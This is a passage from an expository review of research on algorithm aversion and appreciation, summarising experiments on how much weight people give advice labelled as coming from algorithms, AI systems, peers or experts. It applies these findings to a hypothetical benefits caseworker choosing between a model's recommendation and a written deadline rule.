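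In Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had run calculations based on the estimates of participants in a past study. Others read that 163 pounds was the average estimate of participants from a past experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was the average of 415 guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

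Experiments 1B and 1C used more subjective tasks. In 1B, people looked at graphs of ten songs' past positions on the *Billboard* Hot 100 and forecast each song's rank that week. In 1C, they read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. Experiment 2 reused the photograph from 1A, but the human advisor was a single participant instead of a group.

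| Experiment | Task | Human source | Weight on the algorithm's advice | Weight on the human advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A (202 people) | A man's weight | Participants in a past experiment | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B (215) | Song rankings | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C (286) | Romantic attraction | 48 people in another study | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 (154) | A man's weight | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

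All four differences were statistically significant and moderate in size. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds in Experiment 1A would on average have raised their guess by about 6 pounds after advice from the algorithm and about 4 pounds after advice from other participants. Individuals varied a great deal. If the weight people put on the advice followed a normal distribution, which is only roughly true, a random person from the algorithm group would have put more weight on it than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time. The algorithm's advice also raised people's confidence that they were within 10 pounds of the truth by about 9 points out of 100, compared with about 4 points for the other group.

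Because the advice was the same, the gap must come from what people inferred about its source. But Logg and colleagues did not equalise people's beliefs about the two sources. A participant might give an algorithm more weight because she likes machines or because she assumes it is more accurate than a group of strangers, and the weight she gave its advice would look the same in either case.

Logg and colleagues asked 226 people (149 from Experiment 2 and 77 MBA students) to define "algorithm". A research assistant classified 42% of the answers as mathematics, an equation or a calculation, 26% as a step-by-step procedure, 14% as logic or a formula, and 18% as something else. Most people had a reasonable idea of the term, so confusion is unlikely to explain the results. In Experiment 1A, people who were more comfortable with numbers relied somewhat more on the algorithm (r = .21), and older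 participants relied on it as much as younger ones.

### Choosing an advisor, and what researchers expected

The participants in Experiments 1A to 1C saw only one source, and they might have reacted differently if they had also been offered a human alternative. Experiment 2 therefore included a third group of 52 people who chose between advice from the algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm. This was not a demanding test of their preference for algorithms, because the alternative was one unknown person who had looked at the same photograph.

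Experts on judgment failed to predict these results. In Experiment 1D, Logg and colleagues recruited 119 researchers, mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, to read the materials from the attraction experiment and predict its results. Accurate predictions improved their chances of winning $100. On average, they expected participants to put 0.14 more weight on the people's advice than on the algorithm's, but participants had put about 0.11 more on the algorithm's. Graduate students and senior researchers made much the same mistake. This is more evidence about the field than about the public, but it is a good reason not to rely on anyone's intuition about what an overseer will do.

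### How the view explains earlier findings of aversion

Logg and colleagues do not dispute the 2015 results, but they note that participants in the control groups, who had not seen either forecaster perform, either preferred the model to the human or were roughly indifferent. On this reading, people start out willing to use an algorithm and become averse to it after they see it err. Prahl and Van Swol's results fit this pattern, since their participants relied on the computer as much as on the human until the computer gave bad advice.

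They attribute other findings of aversion to what the researchers compared the machine with. Some studies compared an algorithm with the participant's own judgment, and others compared a computer with a doctor of unknown accuracy. In a third group, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a recommender system's, but friends may well be the better source on matters of personal taste. However, in an older study, published in 1998, Dijkstra and colleagues found that people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human.

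This account fits most of the evidence, but people sometimes reject an algorithm before they have seen it make a mistake. In the 2018 test-score experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who could not adjust the model chose their own forecasts over the model's, although they had only read its average error.

### Harder questions and worse advice

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) is the most thorough repetition of the label test. Its three preregistered experiments involved about 1,500 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and estimated again. They read that the advice either came from an algorithm "trained on 5000 images" or was the average of 5,000 other people's guesses.

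The photographs showed between 15 and 5,000 people. Each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one, so the two differed mainly in how many people they showed. In the first experiment, each participant received advice from only one source, and the advice was always the correct count. Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's for easy pictures and about 0.14 more for hard ones.

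In the second experiment, 514 people received advice from both sources, five times each. The algorithm's advantage shrank to 0.03 on easy pictures, which was not statistically significant, and was about 0.07 on hard ones. A plausible reason for the difference is that anyone can count 15 people, but few of us would trust strangers to count thousands. Logg and colleagues had found no link between difficulty and reliance on advice, but they compared how hard different people found the same photograph. Bogert and colleagues varied the difficulty of the pictures, which is a much stronger test.

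Their third experiment made half of the advice wrong by doubling the true count. Participants received no feedback, so they could detect bad advice only by comparing it with the picture and their own estimate. Compared with correct advice, bad advice received about 0.11 less weight when it came from the crowd and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues interpret this as a harsher penalty for the algorithm. However, participants also gave the algorithm's correct advice more weight than the crowd's, and they still gave its bad advice slightly more weight.

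These results qualify both views described so far. In a single experiment, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a crowd's, but they also reacted more strongly when the algorithm's advice looked wrong.

### Appreciation without over-reliance

In the weight-guessing task, people trusted the machine too little. Its advice was one pound away from the truth, yet on average they moved their estimates no more than halfway towards it. These experiments are therefore not a warning that people trust machines too much.

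Participants in Experiment 1A could not have known that the advice was so accurate, but they still should have given it far more than half the weight. The advice was the average of 415 other people's guesses, so a typical participant was in effect the 416th guesser. If her guess was no better than anyone else's, it should have received 1/416 of the total weight, and the advice should have received the rest. This was true whichever description of the advice she read, so both groups gave the advice too little weight, though the algorithm group gave it more than the other group did.

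In a follow-up experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person chosen at random from a pool of 314, and told others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. The best weight is about 0.5 for the person's advice and almost 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation by the usual definition, but they fell short of the best weight by about 0.66 for the algorithm and about 0.26 for the person.

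The attraction task has no such standard. The descriptions of Julia and Mike were identical apart from the pronouns, so both people were evidently invented, and no prediction about their tastes could be right or wrong.

The participants in these experiments also had little to lose. An accurate answer in Experiment 1A earned a place in a raffle for $10, and Bogert and colleagues paid an extra 50 cents to the most accurate fifth of participants. Neither team varied the stakes, so their results do not show whether a person would rely on an algorithm as readily when a claimant's income is at risk. Participants also never saw the algorithm proved wrong. Logg and colleagues defend this design by arguing that many real decisions provide no feedback. A manager who rejects a job applicant, for example, never finds out how well the applicant would have done. The caseworker also gets no feedback on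 much of her work, though her colleagues may have told her about times the model failed.

### Telling people that both sources are equally accurate

If people favour algorithms because they assume algorithms are more accurate, stating the accuracy of both sources should reduce the preference. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that did this. Participants had to judge what period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The advice was based on the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. Everyone read that its source was 80% accurate, and the only difference was whether the source was labelled "AI" or human.

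| Task | Share of answers changed after human advice | Share changed after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The AI label still helped by about 6 percentage points on three of the tasks and hurt by about the same amount on sarcasm. Participants expected an AI to do better than the average person on those three tasks and worse on sarcasm. Stating the accuracy did not remove these expectations.

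Vodrahalli and colleagues also found that the label affected whether people changed their answers but not how far they moved once they did. A difference in average weight on advice could therefore reflect how many people moved rather than how far. For example, if everyone who moves covers three quarters of the distance to the advice, and 60% of people move for an algorithm and 40% for a person, the average weights are 0.45 and 0.30, the same as in Experiment 1A. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots the same data and also finds that people revised their beliefs in similar ways under the two labels.

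The team ran a similar test with 37 dermatologists, who decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They changed their answers 29.7% of the time after "AI" advice and 29.8% after "human" advice. These rates give no sign that the specialists favoured the machine, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

### Strangers and experts

In every experiment by Logg and colleagues described so far, the human source was one or more ordinary participants. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, tested how much this matters. Their participants answered questions such as what percentage of a colour mixture was purple, received a suggestion and answered again. In one experiment, the suggestion came from either an AI system or another Mechanical Turk worker, and both had supposedly outscored most people in an earlier study. Participants put a weight of 0.57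 on the AI's suggestions and 0.45 on the worker's.

In the next experiment, the human source was a group of experts in art education and creativity, and the machine was an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. The result reversed, with 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.58 for the experts. Logg and colleagues used essentially the same kind of algorithm, one that combines ordinary people's answers. It had more influence than ordinary people in their experiments and less than experts in this one.

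Since Hou and Jung had changed both descriptions at once, they ran a third experiment with six.

| Stated source | Weight on its suggestions |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 |
| AI system that outscored most earlier participants | 0.61 |
| Computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Algorithm combining several workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
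| Worker who outscored most earlier participants | 0.41 |

The human sources varied by 0.28 and the machines by only 0.10, so whether a study finds aversion or appreciation may depend more on which human it uses than on which machine. Hou and Jung's survey of earlier work is consistent with this. The studies that found aversion tended to use physicians, financial experts or "a very well qualified person" as the human source, while those that found appreciation mostly used other participants.

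Hou and Jung's samples were small. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or gave unusable answers, 47, 36 and 129 participants remained, well under half of those recruited. They had set these criteria in advance, and each participant saw both a human and a machine, so the exclusions alone are unlikely to have produced the reversal.

Each suggestion was the participant's own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so it contained no information about the correct answer and the best weight to give it was zero. Participants who gave the AI's suggestions a weight of 0.57 were therefore over-relying on them, although they had no way of knowing this. Those who gave the algorithm a weight of 0.45 in Experiment 1A were under-relying on it.

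*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two preregistered studies in which 2,280 people read identical medical advice. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic when they believed it came from an AI, or from a human working with an AI, than when they believed it came from a physician. People do not always act on such ratings. In an experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found a chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than a human advisor, but their donations did not differ between the two.

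In an experiment reported in *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2024), people could buy stock-price forecasts from an algorithm, financial experts or peers. They paid more for the algorithm's forecasts than for the experts', although they relied on the two equally. They earned less because the forecasts were not worth the price.

### Language models as advisors

Recent experiments have replaced the unnamed algorithm with a language model, though most have also changed other parts of the design. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article was written by a human rather than by GPT-2, an early language model. The students put more weight on estimates from ChatGPT and from linguistic experts than on those from their peers. ChatGPT's estimates received more weight than the experts'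 in the main experiment but less in a later one. The ranking resembles Hou and Jung's, but each source gave its own advice, and ChatGPT's was better than the peers', which may partly explain the extra weight it received.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people revised numerical forecasts over 32 rounds. On average, they gave a weight of 0.38 to advice from a company's AI, 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert, so neither AI's advice received more weight than the expert's. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) told people that answers to economic questions came from human economists or AI chatbots and asked whether each answer was correct. People did not systematically favour the economists.

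Label tests are also harder to interpret when the advice comes from a language model, because a paragraph of advice, unlike the number 163, has a style that readers may react to as well as the label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. The researchers kept the facts, figures and recommendation constant, wrote each piece of advice in three styles, and showed it with a correct label, a false label or none. In related work with 285 participants, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that people rated advice in the style of an expert or an online community above advice in the style of an AI, while labels had more selective effects. A model that writes like an expert might therefore gain influence even among people who know it is a model.

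### Formulas, trained models and written rules

None of these experiments included a written rule like the benefits office's deadline. The definitions that Logg and colleagues collected suggest that many people would not sharply separate a rule from a model, since "a step-by-step procedure" describes office instructions as well as software. The algorithm in Experiment 1A "ran calculations", which sounds like a fixed formula, while the one in Bogert and colleagues' experiments was "trained on 5000 images", which sounds like a learned model. Both had more influence than ordinary people. Hou and Jung compared three machine descriptions within one experiment and found no significant differences, but only about 43 people saw each description.

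If the caseworker reacts as these participants did, she will probably give the contractor's model more weight than a stranger's opinion, and perhaps less than a well-regarded senior colleague's. Her deadline is an instruction from her employer rather than advice, and nobody in these experiments had to disobey an instruction to follow the advice.

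## The view that preference follows the task and the machine's perceived ability

On a third view of the evidence, people prefer a machine when they think it is more capable than a person at the task and see no need for individual treatment, and otherwise they prefer a person. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, for example, the "AI" label made advice more influential only on tasks that participants expected an AI to do well. If this view is right, researchers found aversion in some experiments and appreciation in others partly because they chose different tasks.

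### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, reported four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field experiments with over 56,000. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, describe the first experiment, in which people rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm on 26 tasks, including predicting heart disease and recommending a romantic partner. Participants trusted the expert more on 77% of the tasks.

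One of the field experiments used four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the team's summary for marketers, reports that 2.1% of people clicked on the human version for dating advice and 0.5% on the algorithmic one, compared with 1.8% and 1.6% for financial advice. Aversion was therefore much smaller for financial advice, the objective task, but there was no appreciation. Clicks show only interest in a service, however. The four audiences may also have differed, because Facebook's software helps decide who sees each advertisement.

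Castelo and colleagues also changed how people saw a task while keeping the task the same, which is a better test of cause and effect. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it told them that quantifiable data were the best way to choose a partner. In another experiment, people used an algorithm's advice to predict the value of a stock index. Their reliance on it averaged 0.41 if they had read that numerical indicators drive stock prices, but 0.22 if they had read that feelings and intuition do. Among people who first read that algorithms can create art and recognise emotions, the two averages were 0.36 and 0.40, and the effect of the framing disappeared.

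The communication researcher Gabi Schaap (2025) found less evidence of a general aversion in the same two fields. In three experiments, 841 people compared human and algorithmic agents that differed in the benefits they offered and the control they left to the user. Both features affected which agent people accepted, and their relative importance depended on whether the decision was financial or romantic. A preference for a human matchmaker may therefore partly reflect a wish to keep control of the choice.

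### Patients who think their case is different

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed "uniqueness neglect" as a more specific reason for preferring a person. This is the concern that an AI will consider a patient's own characteristics and circumstances less than a human would. Their participants were less likely to use a health service when an AI provided it, and would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than the other way round.

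Several of their experiments tested this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports a more recent study in which a clinician's involvement again affected patients' choices, as did the AI's performance.

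Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that Longoni and colleagues had overlooked an important result. In three of the experiments, people compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or heart surgery. The first provider was always human, and the second was either human or a computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings above 4 favoured the second provider. When the computer had the better record, its average rating ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so people preferred it to the less accurate human. They preferred an equally superior human by a wider margin.

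In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues said they had claimed that patients prefer a human when everything else is equal, not that patients always reject AI. They had also claimed that enough extra accuracy can outweigh this preference. In another of their experiments, people chose between providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. On average, provider type mattered most, accuracy came a close second, and price mattered much less. Being automated lowered a provider's appeal by 29.8 on average, but this effect varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If the individual effects followed a normal distribution, about 28% of participants would have preferred the automated provider at the same accuracy and price.

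Unlike these patients, the caseworker in the benefits office is deciding about somebody else, and the model advises her without replacing her. Either condition was enough to remove the resistance in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, so their results may describe the claimant's feelings about the model better than the caseworker's. The advisory role also mattered in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people who used one AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it most when it made a recommendation they could reject, even though that task was subjective, and least when it drafted emails, where they worried about actions they had not approved.

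### The capability-personalisation framework

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined perceived ability and the need for individual treatment in their Capability–Personalization Framework. They tested it with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined 442 results from 163 earlier studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), these studies involved 93 decision contexts, such as diagnosing cancer or screening job applicants. For each context, coders rated how capable AI seemed and how much the task called for personalisation.

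MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples of tasks that differ in how capable AI seems and how much personalisation they need. Predicting a product's sales and judging the period of a painting seemed to suit AI and to need no personalisation. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films also seemed within AI's abilities, but called for a personal approach. Running an experiment with human participants needed little personalisation, but AI had not proved competent at it.

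Qin and colleagues measured preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means people preferred AI, and a negative one means they preferred humans. The average was 0.27 where AI seemed more capable and personalisation unnecessary, and −0.50 in all other cases. If ratings follow a normal distribution, one random person's rating of the AI would exceed another's rating of the human about 58% of the time when d is 0.27 and about 36% of the time when it is −0.50.

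The second average combines three kinds of context, which the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates. One version of that analysis splits the contexts at the median rating on each dimension. The last column below is an estimate based on the published averages and standard deviations, and it assumes that true effects are normally distributed across studies.

| AI's perceived capability | Need for personalisation | Average d | Range expected to hold 80% of new studies' effects | Share of effects with the opposite sign |
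|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 | 28% |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 | 18% |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 | 25% |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 | 22% |

The average effects have the signs the framework predicts, and those signs stayed the same when Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers or excluded the lower-quality studies. But the effects vary so much that the framework can't reliably predict the result of any single study. Even in the most favourable contexts, more than a quarter of studies should find that people prefer the human.

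The need for personalisation also had no consistent effect. Where AI seemed capable, people were much less favourable to it if the task called for personalisation. Where AI seemed less capable, they were, if anything, more favourable to it on such tasks, though the confidence intervals overlap. Qin and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their framework, which requires only that people prefer AI in the first row and humans in the other three. That is a weaker claim than that each dimension independently affects preferences.

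They also tested whether other features of the tasks predicted appreciation. Thirteen coders rated how far each context involved logical reasoning and how far it involved emotions. None of the combinations that used these ratings significantly predicted appreciation. For impersonal tasks that involved a lot of logical reasoning, the average was −0.20, which is evidence against the idea that people trust algorithms with anything analytical. It is only indirect evidence against Castelo and colleagues, since a task can require reasoning without having a measurable answer. Emotion made little difference once capability was taken into account. Where AI seemed capable, the average was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for others.

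Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment and in studies that showed each participant only one of the two sources. Aversion was stronger in countries with high education and internet use. The most relevant finding for an overseer is that appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Staff who speak well of a model in a survey may therefore follow it less often than their answers suggest.

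### Other averages, and what they can hide

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, people slightly preferred humans to AI (d = −0.21). They responded more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion weakened over time, especially in judgments of competence and performance, and was close to zero in the most recent years.

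They found that consumers responded most negatively to robots and other physical forms of AI, and less negatively to AI assistants and plain algorithms, which appears to conflict with Qin and colleagues' finding on robots. One possible explanation is that a physical body strengthens whatever reaction people already have, so that they like a capable robot more and an unwelcome one less, but neither average is a direct test of this.

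Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic studies, and conclude on the project's data page that resistance to AI is partly an artefact of how researchers study it. People may therefore show less aversion in a real office than in a questionnaire about an imaginary one. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) analysed 287 effects from over 119,000 people and found a similar overall result, a small reluctance to accept AI that has been shrinking.

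An average preference near zero can mean that most people are indifferent, or that two groups with strong and opposite preferences cancel out. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, asked people to make simple choices between a human and an algorithm in various settings, and found them about equally divided. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. They call the findings preliminary. If the results hold up, two caseworkers in the same office could see the same accuracy figures for the model and still disagree about using it.

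Antoniou offers a way to analyse this difference. In her model, a person may favour humans because she believes they are more able, or because she dislikes using algorithms whatever their ability. Let μ be the quality she expects from a source before seeing its work, and s the quality that a particular piece of work appears to have. Let p and k be the precision of her expectation and of the new evidence, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Her estimate of the work's quality is then

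estimated quality = (p·μ + k·s) / (p + k)

A caseworker accepts a recommendation if her estimate of its quality is at least c, which measures how much she dislikes using that kind of source. Suppose she expects a quality of 60 from the model and 70 from a colleague, and each produces a recommendation that looks like an 80. If her expectation and the evidence are equally precise, her estimates are 70 and 75. If the evidence is nine times as precise, they are 78 and 79. More precise evidence shrinks the gap caused by her expectations from 5 points to 1, but it would not reduce a 5-point dislike of using the model.

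On this account, the people who shifted in Sunstein and Reisch's survey may have held mistaken beliefs about algorithms, and those who did not shift may have disliked algorithms. But someone can also believe that a model is accurate on average but inaccurate for people like her. Uniqueness neglect is a belief of this kind, and a general accuracy figure does not address it. The framework's two dimensions may therefore overlap, because "this task needs a personal approach" can mean "the machine will be less accurate about me". Antoniou's own experiment found no aversion, so it could not separate the possible causes of aversion.

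### How much the framework predicts

The articles listed in the supplement include the papers by Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo, Longoni and their colleagues that created the disagreement, so the meta-analysis is better evidence that the framework summarises known results than that it can predict new ones. The coders rated the contexts after the experiments were over, and their ratings stand in for the beliefs of participants from about 2000 to 2022. A coder may also think AI suits a task because people already seem comfortable with it there. In that case, the rating of capability and the preference it is supposed to explain would partly measure the same attitude. A stronger test would collect ratings of new tasks first, publish the predictions, and then measure what other people choose.

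A single rating for each task also leaves out differences within the task. Hou and Jung got opposite results on the same kind of question by changing how they described the human and the machine. Perceived ability also changes, since people think less of a model after seeing it err. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that they had been told, or had seen, were more accurate. After a week of errors from the contractor's model, the caseworker could think much less of it although her job had not changed. The framework can account for this only if researchers measure her opinion of the model separately from her use of it. If they infer her opinion from her use, no result could contradict the framework.

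The content of the advice also matters. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were more reluctant to follow an AI instead of a human when the diagnosis was reassuring than when it was worrying. The source and the type of task were the same in both cases. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of health advice in which people found nurses more credible than AI, but how intuitive the advice seemed often mattered more than who gave it.

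Most of this evidence also concerns people choosing for themselves as consumers, patients or job applicants. Li and colleagues give three reasons to expect professionals to behave differently: their decisions affect other people, they have to justify those decisions, and the consequences are often more serious. The first and third reasons point in opposite directions, since deciding for someone else removed the resistance in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, but Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms less when more was at stake. Averaging the results of consumer studies cannot show which influence is stronger for officials.

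### A rule-bound case and a case that turns on circumstances

The framework compares a machine with a person and does not treat written rules separately, so applying it to the benefits office means extending it somewhat. In the first case, a claim arrives nine days late with no explanation. Checking a date requires no personal treatment, and a machine can do it at least as well as a person, so the framework predicts that the caseworker will be happy to leave the check to software.

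The office's model, however, recommends granting the claim, and her reaction will depend on what she thinks its task is. If the task is to apply the deadline, the model has miscounted the days, so she will think it less capable and probably refuse the claim, as the rule requires. If the task is to identify people who are entitled to the money, she may think a model trained on years of decisions has detected something the deadline doesn't account for, and she could then reasonably follow it. The average of 0.27 cannot show which reaction is more likely, because it measures preferences between machines and people, not between machines and rules.

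Now suppose the claimant was in hospital when the deadline passed. The case calls for individual treatment, so the framework predicts that the caseworker will prefer her own judgment to either procedure, even if she thinks the model is very capable. Between the two procedures, it predicts that she will prefer whichever seems to take more account of the claimant's situation. That could be the model, particularly if the contractor tells her that it considers individual circumstances. Describing medical AI as personalised removed patients' resistance to it. A rule with an exception for serious illness might appeal to her just as much.

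The framework would also predict an override if the caseworker merely felt that this claimant was special, even though nothing unusual had happened. Meehl's broken-leg test may justify an override because of the hospital stay, but probably not because of that feeling alone.

The caseworker and the claimant may also disagree about which kind of case it is. MIT Sloan makes the same point about hiring, where a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal while applicants see their applications as deeply personal. Liu, Häubl and Castelo (2026) report in *Consumers with Weaker Applications Are Less Receptive to Algorithmic Evaluation* that people with weaker applications are less open to having an algorithm assess them. A claimant who has missed a deadline has a weak application on paper and good reason to want a person to read the letter, but a caseworker who handles dozens of late claims a week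 may see the case as a routine date check.

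## The view that overseers will side with the written rule

A fourth view holds that the caseworker has a strong reason to follow the written rule, whatever she thinks of the model, because she has to answer for her decision, perhaps to a supervisor, an auditor or a court. She can cite the rule's deadline in her letter to the claimant, who could have read the rule beforehand and known what to expect. If the decision later looks bad, she can defend it by showing that someone with authority wrote the rule and that she applied it correctly.

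A decision based on the model's advice is harder for her to defend. She can report that the model recommended a grant, but she cannot name the instruction that led to it, and she may not know whether the model would recommend the same for the next late claim. Her own impression of the letter is harder still to defend. Some physicians already worry about defending decisions that involve AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study of AI in psychiatry, one asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

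American malpractice law appears to encourage the same caution, because its traditional standard is the care that other doctors normally give. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes legal scholars who conclude that the safest way for doctors to use AI is to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. The scholars regret this, because an AI that outperforms doctors will sometimes recommend something different, and doctors have a legal reason to ignore those recommendations.

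The case for the rule therefore depends on how people react to those who follow rules and those who make exceptions. Much of the evidence comes from moral dilemmas, where the rule is a prohibition such as "do not kill" rather than an office deadline.

### Advisors who keep to moral rules

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, participants read a dilemma and then advice from either a human expert or an AI. Utilitarian advice recommended whatever would do the most good overall, even if that meant killing someone. Non-utilitarian advice kept to a duty, such as not killing. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and a character must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding the group.

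Study 1 (1,008 people) used only dilemmas about killing. Study 2 (1,030 people) added milder dilemmas about helping, such as whether to donate to a malaria charity or to a fundraiser for a child at one's son's school. The table gives standardised coefficients, which are roughly differences in standard deviations.

| Rating | Human rather than AI advisor, Study 1 | Human rather than AI advisor, Study 2 | Non-utilitarian rather than utilitarian advice, Study 2 |
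|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the advisor | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Willingness to rely on the advisor again | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Blame for someone who follows the advice | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

People trusted human advisors more than AI ones, but in Study 2 the content of the advice mattered more than its source. The last row is the most relevant to an overseer. Participants put less blame on someone who followed advice to keep to a duty than on someone who followed advice to serve the greater good.

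In Study 1, however, people trusted utilitarian advisors less only when the death was the means of saving others, as with the baby. They trusted utilitarian advisors more when the death was a side effect, such as when poisonous gas is diverted from a room with several patients into a room with one person. About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, compared with 42% when the death was the means, so people may have trusted whoever agreed with them.

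Myers and Everett checked this by controlling statistically for agreement. In Study 2, the advantage of non-utilitarian advice then fell to 0.11 in dilemmas about killing and disappeared in dilemmas about helping. The coefficient for agreement was 0.63 in the killing dilemmas and 0.49 in the helping dilemmas. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) likewise found that people tend to favour those who share their moral outlook. A claimant who thinks the deadline is unjust may therefore not place more trust in a caseworker who applies it.

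In the dilemmas about killing, the penalty that remained was larger for human advisors than for AIs. Participants expected AIs to give utilitarian advice and were more surprised when the AIs did not. If this carries over to the benefits office, a caseworker who waives a rule to get a good result could lose more trust than a model that recommends doing so.

### Predictability and exceptions

Study 3 tested whether people value consistency for its own sake. In its larger version, Study 3b, 377 people read about James, whose workplace contains a bomb. The bomber will cancel the explosion if James kills one colleague, which would save five others. In one variant James became Julie, which should make no moral difference. In another, the killing would save about 1,000 people, which arguably does make a difference. Participants then rated four advisors:

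| Advisor | James, 5 saved | Julie, 5 saved | James, 1,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Do not kill | Do not kill | Do not kill |
| Always sacrifices | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Responds to the numbers | Do not kill | Do not kill | Kill |
| Responds to the irrelevant change | Do not kill | Kill | Do not kill |

People put the most trust in the advisor who always refused and the least in the one who responded to the irrelevant change. The effect was large: differences between the advisors explained about 40% of the variation in trust left after accounting for some participants being more trusting than others (partial η² = 0.40). Study 3a, with 189 people, three advisors and the crying-baby dilemma, had a similar result (partial η² = 0.34).

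Myers and Everett's results support the claim that people put more trust in advisors who consistently refused to kill and distrusted those who changed their minds without good reason. Myers and Everett conclude more broadly that people trust consistent advisors more than those who change their minds, even for good reasons. But the advisor who always sacrificed did not earn significantly more trust than the one who responded to the numbers (p = .125), as we would expect if consistency were enough.

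One comparison does strongly favour the rule. Participants agreed about equally, on average, with the advisor who always refused and the one who responded to the numbers, but they trusted the one who always refused more. People can, it seems, accept an exception as right and still prefer to deal with someone who would not have made it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Molly Crockett, that this is because someone who judges by consequences might, in some circumstances, decide to break a rule in their dealings with you.

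In Studies 1 and 2, the more people agreed with a human's advice, the more they expected to agree with that person next time, but agreeing with an AI's advice did little to raise their expectations of its future advice. A caseworker who thinks the model is right about one claim may likewise hesitate to rely on it for the next, whereas she already knows what the deadline will require.

### When breaking a rule earns trust

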